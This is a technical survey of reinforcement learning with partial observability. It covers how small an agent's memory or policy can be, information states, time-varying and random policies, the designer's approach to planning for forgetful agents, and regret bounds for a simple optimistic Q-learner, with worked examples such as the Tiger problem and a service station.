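The smallest adequate memory can be smaller than the one obtained by merging all histories that have the same future. *POMDP Categorization Based on Agent Memory* (Ivanov, 2025) gives an example in which an agent receives five observations, each 0 or 1, and must then say whether at least three of them were 1. A counter with four nodes is enough, for counts of zero, one, two, and three or more. After four observations, the histories 0000 and 0001 have the same future, because neither can reach a count of three, yet the counter keeps them apart. An agent that merged them would have to know that only one observation remained. Since histories of different lengths have different futures, merging by future leaves at least five classes. The counter is smaller because it ignores the time, even though it keeps some distinctions that no longer matter.

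### Finding the policy and writing it down

A good policy may be small and still be hard to find. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis compared planning with visible and hidden states. A planner that can see the state can compute an optimal policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. When the state is hidden and the number of steps is fixed (a finite horizon), the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers consider a fast general method even less likely for such problems than for NP-complete ones, which include many scheduling and routing tasks.

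*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* reports a 1999 proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that, over an infinite horizon, it is undecidable whether a POMDP has a policy that reaches a given level of reward. This means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. The proof covers the main ways of adding up rewards over an infinite future.

Both results apply to a planner that knows the rules perfectly and concern the hardest cases. They do not establish how large the best policy is. Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, points out that the answer to an undecidable question can be very short. For example, one bit is enough to record whether a given program ever stops, although no algorithm can find that bit for every program.

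Liberatore studies the size of policies for an observer who sees everything. So far, such an observer's policy has needed one entry per state, so it is small only if there are few states. But in many problems, a state is described by a set of variables. Ten coins, for example, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of heads and tails. The rule "action *i* tosses coin *i*" describes the whole problem in one line, but a full table of transition probabilities has about ten million entries. With 30 yes-or-no variables, a policy that lists an action for every state has more than a billion entries.

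A policy sometimes has a shorter description, such as "always do the same thing", whatever the number of states. Liberatore considers policies written as circuits, networks of logic gates that take the variables as input and output an action. He proves that for some problems, even the smallest circuit for an optimal policy grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem's description. The proof assumes that a standard hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse, which most researchers believe. An observer who sees the state therefore avoids the growth that comes from the length of the history, but may still need a large policy because of the number of variables.

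It can also be hard to confirm that a smaller policy is good enough. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, asks when a designer can remove an input without changing the best actions in any state. In one example, a vehicle controller has eight yes-or-no sensors, but only two affect whether it should brake, steer or continue, so the designer can drop the other six. But if a circuit calculates the value of each action, checking whether even one sensor is unnecessary is coNP-complete in general. The designer has to rule out every pair of states that differ only in that sensor's reading and require different actions, since a single such pair would show that the sensor matters.

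Checking only the situations that have occurred may underestimate how large a policy must be. Simas tested a program that recognises handwritten digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve the program's answers on 510 test images, but 15 were needed to preserve them on every possible combination of values.

### Bodies that make many policies equivalent

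Small controllers often work because the body and its surroundings produce part of the behavior. The Passive Dynamic Walker, a mechanical device with legs like a person's, walks down a slope without a controller, because gravity and the shape of its legs produce the steps. In *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014) calculate how much smaller a controller can be because of such effects.

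Their agent has no memory and chooses each action from its current sensor reading. The agent's body counts as part of the world. In state *s*, the sensors give reading *o* with probability β(o | s). The policy then chooses action *a* with probability π(a | o), and the world moves to state *s′* with probability α(s′ | s, a). Together these give the probability of each movement of the world:

P(s′ | s) = Σₒ Σₐ β(o | s) π(a | o) α(s′ | s, a)

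Two policies that give the same probabilities here are equivalent. They may send different commands to the motors, but someone watching the robot would see the same behaviour.

A policy of this kind consists of |O|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities for each reading must add up to 1. The behaviour may depend on far fewer. Montúfar and colleagues call the number of independent ways in which it can vary the *embodied behaviour dimension*, *d*, and prove that

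d ≤ rank(β) · rank(α)

The rank of β is the number of independent patterns in how the sensors respond to the world. The rank of α is the number of independent differences between the effects of the actions.

For example, suppose a robot has ten possible readings and four motor commands, so that its policy consists of 10 × 3 = 30 numbers. Its world contains only three kinds of situation, each of which produces its own random mixture of the ten readings. Two of the commands bend the knee and the other two leave it alone. The rank of β is then three and the rank of α is one, so *d* is at most three, because only the probability of bending the knee in each kind of situation matters. If the knee is already fully bent in one of these situations, *d* falls to two, since no command makes a difference there.

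Because so many policies are equivalent, a controller needs to represent only one from each group of equivalent policies. Montúfar and colleagues show that it can always use a policy with very little randomness. If *R* different readings occur while the robot behaves in a certain way, some equivalent policy gives positive probability to at most *R* + *d* combinations of reading and action. Each reading needs at least one action, which accounts for *R* of these combinations and leaves at most *d* for random choices.

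They apply this to a conditional restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network in which a layer of hidden units, switching on and off at random, connects the readings to the actions. Such a network can produce every behaviour that is possible in those situations if it has at least

R + d − 1

hidden units.

To test this formula, Montúfar and colleagues simulated a six-legged robot with twelve joints. They divided the position of each joint and the command to each motor into 16 levels, which gives 16¹², or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, possible readings and as many possible actions. By their lower bound, a network would need at least 8 × 10²⁶ hidden units to represent every policy for this robot.

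They then recorded the robot walking with a standard gait and kept the most common readings, enough to cover 80% of the recording. Only 63 different readings remained, and the estimate of *d* was three, so the formula gave 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units. For each network size from one to 100 hidden units, they trained 100 networks to imitate the gait and tested each network ten times. The original controller walked 20.6 metres in 30 seconds. The best networks came close to this distance at about 65 hidden units.

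The agreement is good, but it depends on some choices. The researchers picked the 80% cutoff by looking at the recording, before they had the results. They also judged each network size by its best run out of a thousand. The recording covered only one gait, and the robot never tried most combinations of reading and action, so the estimate of three describes this way of walking rather than everything its body could do. Montúfar and colleagues called the predicted size tight in the 2014 version, but in the version published in 2015 they described it more cautiously as "close to the minimal sufficient value".

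The number of readings accounts for 63 of the 65 units. The robot can use a small network partly because walking exposes it to only a tiny fraction of the situations its sensors could register. An observer who listed every possible reading would greatly overestimate the size of the policy the robot needs.

### Surroundings that serve as memory

The walking robot needed no memory because its current joint positions gave it enough information to choose its next move. An agent can also use its surroundings to store what it would otherwise have to remember. Suppose the Tiger agent has a peg in the middle of a row of seven holes. After each report, it moves the peg one hole towards the side where it heard the tiger, and when the peg reaches either end, it opens the door on the other side. If moving the peg doesn't reduce its score, the agent can earn the same 5.2 points as the seven-node controller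 without using any memory. It only has to look at the peg and notice whether it has just heard a report. However, its policy still needs an entry for each position of the peg, so its list of decisions is no shorter.

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other observation earlier. For example, a reader named Alice folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she sees the folded page, she can be sure she saw it unfolded before.

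They prove that if a history contains an artifact, the agent can drop one earlier observation without losing any information about the next one. Write *H* for the full history, *H′* for the history without the earlier observation *o′*, and I(X; Y) for the information that *Y* provides about *X*. Then

I(next observation; H) = I(next observation; H′) + I(next observation; o′ | H′)

The last term is what *o′* adds for someone who already knows *H′*. It is zero because *H′* contains the artifact, which determines *o′*. If a history contains several artifacts that point to different earlier observations, the agent can drop one observation for each artifact.

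The proof requires more of an artifact than the definition suggests. The artifact must determine what the agent observed at a particular step, but a folded corner shows only that Alice saw the page unfolded at some time. The exact time could matter in a world where later events depend on it.

In their experiments, Martin and colleagues measure an agent's memory by the number of weights it can adjust. The agent searches a grid of 13 × 13 cells for a goal, earns one point when it arrives, and then starts again. Each cell has a faint pattern of random dots. The agent sees the pixels around its position, but they don't show walls, the goal or the agent itself. It learns to estimate the value of each action as a weighted sum of those pixels. In some runs, the shortest path to the goal is visible on the floor.

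| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path visible | Fading trail left by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

Averaged over 30 runs, an agent with 16 weights and a visible path earned more than three times as much total reward as an agent with 64 weights and no path. It earned about as much as an agent with 400 weights and no path.

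This effect is large, but it isn't clearly an effect of memory. The experimenters drew the path, so it contained information about the route that the agent had never had. Geometric landmarks also helped some agents, probably by making it easier for them to tell where they were. The agents with fewer weights also saw a smaller part of the image, so the experiment did not vary capacity alone.

The fading trail is a better test because it records only where the agent has been, and its benefit was much smaller. Martin and colleagues count the trail as a replacement for memory if an agent with it does significantly better than a larger agent without it. This happened at only one size, when an agent with 256 weights and a trail earned 7,599 and an agent with 400 weights and no trail earned 6,434. But 6,434 is a low score for comparison, since even the agent with 256 weights earned 6,842 without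 a trail.

These agents also left their trails automatically. Learning to leave a useful mark on purpose may be harder. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) argue in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* that writing a note or tidying a workspace earns no immediate reward, and that an agent that treats its current observation as the full state will tend to mistake the later benefit for noise. They did not test this conceptual argument in an experiment. The Tiger agent with the peg would face the same difficulty, because moving the peg helps only if the agent later acts on its position.

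### The size that a learner settles at

The controllers described so far have fixed rules, but a learner changes its behaviour over time. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) measures the size of such an agent by the number of states it can be in. An agent state includes everything inside the agent, including its memory, its weights and the progress of its learning. A *bounded agent* has a finite number of these states. A program with a million bits of memory can have up to 2^1,000,000 of them.

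Most of an agent's states may become unnecessary once it has finished learning. Abel and colleagues define the *minimal size* of an agent at time *t* as the smallest number of states needed to reproduce its behaviour from then on, whatever it has experienced up to that point. This number can never increase, because an agent that can reproduce all of the behaviour from time *t* can also reproduce the part that begins one step later. Since it is also a whole number and never falls below one, it must eventually stop changing. The value at which it stops is the agent's *limiting size* in that environment.

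A learner with a million bits of memory might play the Tiger game repeatedly and eventually always open a door when one side leads by three reports. Its limiting size is then seven, the same as the number of nodes in the table. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among the same few options and nothing else changes, a learner that settles on one option has a limiting size of one. An agent that eventually acts only on its latest observation has a limiting size of at most |O|, and one that eventually uses only the last *k* observations has a limiting size of at most |O|ᵏ.

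The limiting size depends on the environment as well as the agent, and it does not measure the agent's success. A learner that settles on the worst option in a bandit problem also has a limiting size of one. The definition is strict because the smaller agent must match the learner exactly after every history that could have occurred. Abel and colleagues doubt that Q-learning, a standard method that keeps adjusting its estimates of how good each action is, meets this condition by any fixed time in many random environments. An unlucky run of rewards could still make it switch to a different action.

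## What is lost when the agent acts on a summary of its history?

In the Tiger problem, an agent that keeps only the number of reports that the tiger is on the left minus the number that it is on the right earns as much as an agent that remembers every report. An agent that kept only the latest report would earn far less. To isolate the loss caused by forgetting, suppose that someone who knows the environment gives the agent the best policy its summary allows. If the agent still earns less than one that knows the rules and remembers everything, the difference is due to its summary.

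### When a summary loses nothing

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, give two conditions under which a summary loses nothing. Write zₜ for the agent state, which the agent computes from its history hₜ. The agent state must predict the reward as well as the full history does:

E[rₜ | hₜ, aₜ] = r̂(zₜ, aₜ)

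It must also predict its own next value as well as the full history does:

P(zₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) = P̂(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

An agent state that meets both conditions is an *information state*. The belief state and the lead in the Tiger problem are both examples. A summary that never changes always predicts its own next value but usually fails to predict the reward.

An information state doesn't have to predict everything the agent will see. Suppose a lamp in the Tiger room alternated between red and blue while the agent listened. The lead would not predict the next colour, but it would still predict the reward and the next lead. But because an information state must predict the reward, the agent can't merge histories that lead to the same observations but different rewards. Nixon's method can merge such histories in the repeated Tiger game.

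To see why the two conditions are enough, start at the last step of a task with a deadline. Only the immediate reward matters there, and by the first condition its expected value depends on the agent state and the action. The best action therefore depends only on the agent state, and so does the value of being in that position. One step earlier, the agent must weigh the immediate reward against the value of the next agent state, and the second condition gives the probability of each next agent state. The same argument then applies to the step before that, and so on back to the start. This method of working backwards is *dynamic programming*. Without a deadline, and with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, it becomes a single equation for the value V of each agent state:

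V(z) = maxₐ [ r̂(z, a) + γ Σ P̂(z′ | z, a) V(z′) ]

Sinha and Mahajan state the resulting theorem: a policy that always takes the maximising action is optimal, even among policies that use the full history.

In the Tiger problem, the calculation shows why the agent should not open a door at a lead of two. Opening is worth 6.7. If the agent listens, it pays 1, and the lead either grows to three, which is worth 9.40, or falls to one, which is worth 6.16. The respective probabilities are 0.829 and 0.171, so listening is worth

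0.829 × 9.40 + 0.171 × 6.16 − 1 ≈ 7.8

The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Ivanov's four-node counter always gives the right answer, although it is not an information state. Because it doesn't record the time, it can't be used to predict when the agent will receive its reward.

### A policy that has to change with time

When the conditions fail, the agent may do better if it varies its response to the same agent state. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, describe a world with states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The agent starts in state 1 and sees only whether its state's number is odd or even. In each state, one of two actions is correct. The correct action earns 1 point and moves the agent to the next state, while the wrong one loses 1 point and sends it back to state 1. Action 0 is correct in states 1, 2, 4,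 7, 11, 16 and so on, with gaps that grow by one each time. Action 1 is correct in the others.

An agent that knows these rules and remembers its actions always knows which state it is in. It earns 1 point at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 points when γ is 0.9.

Now suppose the agent state is only the latest observation. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step, and four such policies involve no randomness.

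| Action on "odd" | Action on "even" | States visited | Rewards | Total for γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, repeating | 1, 1, −1, repeating | 4.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 2, repeating | 1, −1, repeating | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | always 1 | always −1 | −10 |

The best deterministic stationary policy earns (1 + γ − γ²)/(1 − γ³), or about 4.0. Sinha and colleagues searched by simulation for a better stationary policy and found that allowing random choices made almost no difference.

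But if the policy may change with time, the agent can earn the full 10 points. Nothing in this world is random, so the designer can write down the correct actions in advance (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on), and the agent can follow the list without observing anything. The agent needs a clock and an endless list, because the sequence never settles into a repeating pattern.

A compromise is to repeat a finite list of rules. Sinha and colleagues tried every such policy with a period of up to ten steps. The best policy with a period of three earns 7.48 points, compared with 8.81 for a period of five and 9.61 for a period of nine. A longer period isn't always better. The best policy with a period of four earns only 6.18, because a cycle of three rules does not fit into a cycle of four.

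Under the policy that earns 7.48, the agent acts correctly in states 1 to 5 and deliberately makes a mistake in state 6, which sends it back to state 1 just as the cycle of rules starts again. If it acted correctly in state 6, it would reach state 8, make a mistake there and return to state 1 at the wrong point in the cycle. That would cause a second mistake and lower the total to 7.03.

An agent can also use a clock to preserve something it has seen. In another of their examples, the agent learns at the start whether its goal is up or down, walks along a corridor of identical cells and must turn toward the goal at the end. It earns 1 point for a correct turn and loses 1 for a wrong one. If it remembers only its last few observations and the corridor is longer than that, it can do no better than guessing, which averages zero points.

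A policy with a period of three always earns the point using only the latest observation. If the goal is up, the agent leaves at once, and if it is down, the agent waits one step first. In the corridor, it follows a fixed cycle of two steps forward and one pause. Waiting at the start makes it reach the end at a different point in the cycle, so the policy can prescribe "up" at one point and "down" at the other. The agent's position and the clock together record what it saw, although its agent state does not.

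### A policy that has to be random

An agent without a clock can sometimes do better by choosing actions at random. Sinha and Mahajan's second example has three states, 0, 1 and 2. The agent starts in state 0 and receives no observations. Action 0 earns −1, 0 or 2 points in the three states respectively, and action 1 always earns −0.5. The agent state is constant, so a stationary policy is just a probability *p* of choosing action 1. When γ is 0.9, the best value of *p* is about 0.39, which earns more than always choosing action 0 or always choosing action 1.

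A simpler set of moves makes the effect easy to check by hand. Keep these rewards, but suppose that action 1 moves the agent from state 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, and leaves it in state 2 once it is there. Action 0 never moves it. The values of the three states are then

V₂ = (2(1 − p) − 0.5p) / (1 − γ)

V₁ = (−0.5p + γp V₂) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

V₀ = (−(1 − p) − 0.5p + γp V₁) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If the agent always chooses action 0, it stays in state 0 and its total is −10. If it always chooses action 1, it reaches state 2 but never collects the 2 points there, and its total is −5. With *p* at its best value, about 0.35, it earns 4.2. (This value differs from the 0.39 for Sinha and Mahajan's world because the moves there are different.) A policy with a clock would choose action 1 twice and then action 0 forever, and earn 15.25. A random policy without a clock follows that order only by luck.

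Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan first reported both effects in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994). They use an even smaller world, with two states that look the same and two actions, A and B. In the first state, B earns R points and moves the agent to the second, while A loses R points and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state the actions are reversed, so A earns R points and moves the agent back. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the totals are as follows.

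| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always the same action | −8 at best |
| A or B with equal probability | 0 |
| A and B in turn | 8 at worst |
| Correct action every time, for an observer who sees the state | 10 |

These gaps all grow in proportion to R, so confusing just two states can reduce the agent's reward by any amount. The online essay *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* points out that the agent must not see its rewards as they arrive, because they would reveal the state. Choosing at random also helps in the absent-minded driver problem, a decision theory puzzle about a driver who can't tell two motorway exits apart.

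Singh and colleagues recommended searching for random policies rather than policies that vary with time. They argued that time-varying policies need memory to track the time, and that an agent with memory might as well use it to estimate the state. This is a fair objection to an endless list of rules, but in their own example one bit of memory is enough to alternate between A and B, which raises the agent's total from 0 to at least 8.

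Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, study agents with no memory beyond the latest observation, but the same problem arises for agents with memory. They show how to redescribe an agent with memory as one without it by moving the memory into the environment and splitting each time step in two. In the first half, the agent sees its old memory and the new observation and chooses what to store. In the second half, it sees what it stored and chooses how to act. The agent now responds only to its current observation, in a larger environment whose rules alternate between the two halves.

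### One agent as a team

Dynamic programming fails in these examples because the meaning of an agent state depends on the policy. In the world of numbered states, an agent that always chooses action 0 settles into visiting states 1, 2 and 3 in turn, so "odd" means state 1 half the time and state 3 the other half. If the agent instead chooses 0 on "odd" and 1 on "even", "odd" eventually always means state 1. The value of seeing "odd" therefore depends on earlier choices as well as later ones, so the designer can't calculate it by working backwards from the end. A belief state avoids this problem because, given the history, the probabilities of the hidden states don't depend on the policy that chose the actions.

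Mahajan (2025), in a seminar talk also titled *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, treats the agent at each time step as a separate decision maker. Each decision maker knows everything the earlier ones knew if the agent remembers everything, but may lack some of it if the agent forgets. A forgetful agent is then like a team whose members agree on a plan beforehand but can't meet again. Each member affects what the next one sees and can pass on only what the update rule keeps. Control engineers call this a decentralised control problem, and their methods for teams of controllers also work for a single agent with an imperfect memory.

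### How a designer can plan for a forgetful agent

In the *designer's approach*, someone who knows the model chooses a rule for every time step before the agent starts. The designer sees nothing while the agent runs, but can calculate the joint probability ξₜ(s, z) that the environment is in state *s* and the agent is in agent state *z* at time *t*. If the rule πₜ(a | z) gives the probability of each action, the next joint distribution is

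ξₜ₊₁(s′, z′) = Σ ξₜ(s, z) πₜ(a | z) T(s′ | s, a) O(o | s′, a)

where the sum covers every combination of *s*, *z*, *a* and *o* for which the agent's update rule produces z′. The expected reward at time *t* is the sum of ξₜ(s, z) πₜ(a | z) R(s, a). Both depend only on the current joint distribution and the chosen rule, so ξₜ is an information state for the designer. Dynamic programming therefore works again, with whole rules in place of actions:

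V(ξ) = max over π of [ reward(ξ, π) + γ V(ξ′) ]

Mahajan applies this to an agent that must decide which of two hypotheses, H₀ or H₁, is true. H₀ is true with probability 0.7. At each step, a sensor reads 0 or 1. It reads 0 in 70% of cases if H₀ is true, and 1 in 80% of cases if H₁ is true. The agent can declare a hypothesis, which ends the task, or take another reading for a penalty of 0.01. When H₀ is true, a correct declaration earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. When H₁ is true, the gain or loss is 2 points. The discount factor is 0.95, and the agent remembers only the latest reading.

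The designer starts with the probabilities of the four combinations.

| | Sensor reads 0 | Sensor reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| H₀ true | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| H₁ true | 0.06 | 0.24 |

There are three possible responses to each reading, which makes nine rules without randomness. The best first rule is to declare H₀ on a 0 and continue on a 1. Its expected reward at this step is

0.49 × 1 − 0.06 × 2 − 0.45 × 0.01 ≈ 0.37

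The agent is still running only if it has read a 1, so the remaining probabilities are 0.21 for H₀ and 0.24 for H₁. The second reading divides each of these again.

| | Second reading is 0 | Second reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| H₀ true | 0.147 | 0.063 |
| H₁ true | 0.048 | 0.192 |

The best rule is now to declare H₁ on a 1 and continue on a 0, the reverse of the earlier rule. This adds another 0.32, or 0.30 after discounting. The best plan keeps alternating between these two rules and earns about 0.81 in total.

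The agent can't remember its first reading, but under this plan it doesn't need to, because it reaches the second step only if that reading was a 1. A second 1 therefore makes H₁ about 75% likely, whereas the first 1 made it only 53% likely. A stationary policy has to treat both 1s the same way. The best stationary policy without randomness declares whichever hypothesis matches the first reading and earns 0.64. The best that Mahajan found with randomness earns 0.65. It declares H₀ on a 0, but on a 1 it declares H₁ with probability 0.72 and otherwise continues.

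In general, the best plan may never repeat. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of agent states, because there are |A|^|Z| deterministic rules to choose from at each step, where |A| is the number of actions and |Z| is the number of agent states. With three actions, there are nine rules for two agent states and 59,049 for ten. The designer must also track probabilities for every pair of environment state and agent state. Mahajan therefore regards the approach as practical only for small models.

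### Why a time-varying plan needs no randomness

The designer can ignore random rules if the plan may change with time. For any random plan, the designer could toss all the coins before the agent starts, one for each combination of time step and agent state. Each set of results fixes one action for every combination, giving a deterministic plan. The value of the random plan is the average value of these deterministic plans, weighted by their probabilities. At least one of them must be as good as the average, so the designer can use it instead.

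The argument fails for stationary policies. If we toss the coins in advance, they may assign action A to an agent state at one time and action B to the same agent state later. The resulting plan is deterministic but not stationary. Randomness can help an agent without a clock because it lets the agent respond differently to the same agent state at different times.

Sinha and Mahajan prove the result from the shape of the designer's value function, and believe it to be new. Each random rule is a mixture of deterministic ones, and the designer's value is a convex function of the rule, which means that a mixture is never worth more than the corresponding average of its parts. Some deterministic rule is therefore always among the best. For a given agent state, the best achievable rewards are ordered as follows:

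stationary deterministic ≤ stationary random ≤ time-varying deterministic = time-varying random ≤ full history

With an information state, all of these are equal.

### Summaries that are nearly good enough

Few practical summaries meet the two conditions exactly. The last few frames of a video game usually don't, and neither, usually, does the memory of a recurrent neural network, which updates a list of numbers after each observation. Subramanian and colleagues therefore ask how much the agent can lose if its summary meets the conditions only approximately.

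The designer starts with a model of the agent state, consisting of an estimated reward r̂(z, a) and estimated probabilities P̂(z′ | z, a). This model may be wrong. The designer finds the best policy for it by dynamic programming, as if the agent state were a true information state. Two numbers measure the error at time *t*, taking the worst case over all histories and actions:

- εₜ is the difference between the true expected reward and r̂;
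- δₜ is the distance between the true probabilities of the next agent state and P̂.

One way to measure this distance is to take the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of agent states. Let ε and δ be averages of εₜ and δₜ over time, with later steps discounted by γ, and let span(V) be the difference between the highest and lowest values in the model. The agent then loses at most

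2 / (1 − γ) × [ε + γ δ span(V)]

compared with the best policy that uses the full history. The first term in the brackets is the error in the immediate reward. The second is the error in the value of what comes next, because misplacing a probability of δ can change an average of V by at most δ times its span. Such errors can occur at every step, and dividing by 1 − γ adds them up. The factor of 2 arises because the model may undervalue the best policy and also overvalue the one the designer chooses.

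Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and span(V) has its largest possible value of 10. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 20 × (0.01 + 0.09) = 2 points out of a possible 10. Nine tenths of this comes from the error in predicting the next agent state. When γ is 0.99, which gives the distant future more weight, the same errors give a bound of 200 points. This guarantees nothing, because the agent can't earn more than 100 in total.

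The result also covers agents that keep their full history but have slightly wrong models, and agents that round their beliefs. In Mahajan's version for rounding, if every belief moves by at most 0.01 and the other numbers stay the same, the loss is at most 5.6 points out of 10. Mahajan reports that this improves on an earlier bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is ten here.

The bound gives no information for the world of numbered states. The agent sees "odd" in both state 1 and state 3, but action 0 earns 1 point in one and loses 1 in the other. Any single estimate of the reward is off by at least 1 in one of these states, so ε is at least 1. The bound is therefore at least 20 points, which is the most that any policy could lose when each reward is between −1 and 1. The best stationary policy on the latest observation loses about 6.

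## When can a learner with little memory still do well?

The designer in the previous section knew how the environment worked and chose the best policy the agent's summary allowed. A learner with the same summary has to find a good policy by trial and error. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) describe such a learner and prove a limit on how much reward it loses, however complex its environment is.

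### A value for each agent state

The designer gives the agent a fixed rule *f* for updating its agent state and a reward function with values between 0 and 1.

The agent also keeps two tables, each with one entry for every pair of agent state and action. Q(s, a) is its estimate of the total discounted reward if it takes action *a* in agent state *s* and acts well afterwards. N(s, a) counts how often it has tried that action in that state.

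In the simpler of two versions, the agent has a fixed planning horizon τ, which sets the discount factor at γ = 1 − 1/τ. Every value in the first table starts at τ, the highest total possible. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It takes the action with the highest value in its current agent state *s*, choosing at random if there is a tie.
2. It receives an observation, adds one to N(s, a) and uses *f* to compute the next agent state s′.
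3. It moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + β/√N(s, a).
4. If the new value is above τ, it lowers it to τ.

This is ordinary Q-learning except for the last term of the target, which is a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. The bonus halves each time the number of tries quadruples. An untested action therefore looks better than it probably is, and the agent keeps trying it until the estimate falls.

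The third step moves the value (1 + 2τ)/(N + 2τ) of the way to its target on the Nth update. With a horizon of τ = 10 steps, the first update replaces the starting value completely, the tenth covers 70% of the distance and the hundredth covers 17.5%.

In the full version, the agent lengthens its planning horizon at steps 20, 40, 80 and so on, each time setting it to the fifth root of the number of steps so far. It also adds the increase in the horizon to every value, which keeps the values optimistic, and resets the counts to zero. The next update of each entry then replaces the old value, so the agent in effect starts learning again. The agent waits to plan further ahead because doing so requires more accurate estimates, and so more data. It needs 100,000 steps to reach a horizon of ten and ten billion to reach 100.

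### Distortion and averaging time

How well this agent does depends partly on which histories its agent state merges. Let Q*(h, a) be the best total discounted reward that any policy could earn after history *h* and action *a*, even one that remembers everything. The *distortion* for horizon τ is

Δ = max over s and a of [highest Q*(h, a) − lowest Q*(h, a)]

where *h* ranges over all histories that lead to agent state *s*. An information state has zero distortion, because it determines the value of every action.

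The second quantity, a policy's *averaging time*, measures how long it takes to judge the policy. It is the smallest number *L* such that, from any history and for any *T*, the policy's expected average reward over the next *T* steps is within *L/T* of its long-run average. If a policy earns nothing for 50 steps from the worst history and then 1 point per step, its averaging time is 50.

Let *S* be the number of agent states, *A* the number of actions and *L* the averaging time of the best policy that uses only the agent state. Dong and colleagues prove that after *T* steps, the agent's regret relative to the best policy on full histories is at most

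(120 √(SA ln(2T²)) + 5L) T^(4/5) + 4Δ̄T + (54SA + 18 ln T) T^(1/5) + 2L⁵

where Δ̄ is the largest distortion for any horizon of *L* or more. Only the second term grows in proportion to *T*, so in the long run the agent loses at most 4Δ̄ per step. The best policy on the agent state can itself lose up to Δ̄ per step, and the other 3Δ̄ comes from the learning method.

A loss of this size can be unavoidable. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has two actions and earns 1 point whenever it switches from one to the other, so switching every time earns 1 point per step. But an agent with only one agent state can't remember what it did last, and if it always takes the same action it earns nothing. Failing to switch loses exactly 1 point at any horizon, so the distortion and the loss are both 1.

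This example covers only policies without randomness. An agent that tosses a coin would switch half the time and lose only 0.5. In a different example, the loss is close to 1 even if the agent can act at random. Suppose each observation names one of 100 actions at random, and only that action earns a point. The distortion is again 1, and an agent whose agent state ignores the observation loses at least 0.99 per step.

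When the distortion is zero, regret over T steps grows as T^(4/5), so the average loss per step shrinks as T^(−1/5). The agent needs 32 times as many steps to halve that loss. Dong and colleagues suspect that a better design could lower the exponent from 4/5, but conjecture that in some environments no learner can get it below 2/3.

The number of environment states does not appear in the bound. Most earlier bounds grow with this number or with the averaging time of the best policy overall. Those bounds guarantee nothing for an agent that uses the web through a screen and keyboard, because its environment has effectively infinitely many states. Here, two environments have the same bound if *S*, *A*, *L* and Δ̄ are the same, however many states each has. A complex environment can still be hard for the agent, but only because it increases the distortion or the averaging time.

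Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is too loose to predict actual performance. With two agent states and two actions, its first term alone exceeds *T*, the most the agent could lose, until about 4 × 10¹⁶ steps.

Even a planner that knows the rules of the environment may do worse than this learner. Dong and colleagues describe one that fits a single value to each agent state by sampling environment states with equal probability. In their example, the agent spends nearly all its time in two environment states, but the planner gives these no more weight than the many others. It therefore overestimates the value of one agent state, and the agent repeatedly incurs a penalty to stay there. The loss grows in proportion to the averaging time, so it can be any multiple of the distortion. The learner instead updates its values only in situations it reaches.

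### The service station

Dong and colleagues test their learner on a simulated service station with room for one customer. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service always takes one step and costs the station $0.50. Slow service is free, and at each step it finishes with probability 1/2. The agent state records only whether a customer is present.

New customers depend on the station's reputation, which the agent state leaves out. Let *W* be the longest service time among the last 12 customers. When the station is free, a new customer arrives with probability

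0.1 + 0.9 e^(−10(W − 1))

This equals 1 if all 12 customers took one step, and about 0.1 otherwise. An agent that always chooses fast service therefore has a customer at every step and earns $0.50 per step, while one that always chooses slow service earns about $0.09.

The problem is difficult because occasional fast service lowers the average profit. If the agent chooses fast service at random for some share of the steps with a customer, the average profit is as follows.

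| Share of fast service | Profit per step |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0.091 |
| 10% | $0.084 |
| 50% | $0.066 |
| 90% | $0.10 |
| 100% | $0.50 |

Even at 90%, at least one of the last 12 customers has usually had to wait. The comparison agents start with slow service and increase the share of fast service only if their estimates suggest that this would earn more. They never switch. The optimistic learner tries fast service anyway, and on average over 200 runs it eventually earned more than they did.

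The guarantee of four times the distortion does not explain this success. Suppose the station is empty because a slow customer has just left. Twelve more customers must come and go before the reputation recovers, and each takes about ten steps to arrive instead of one. The delay costs about 12 × 9 × $0.50 = $54 compared with an empty station that has a perfect reputation. The agent state is the same in both cases, so at long horizons the distortion is at least about $54, while the agent can lose at most $0.50 per step. Distortion can therefore be large even when fast service is the right choice for every customer.

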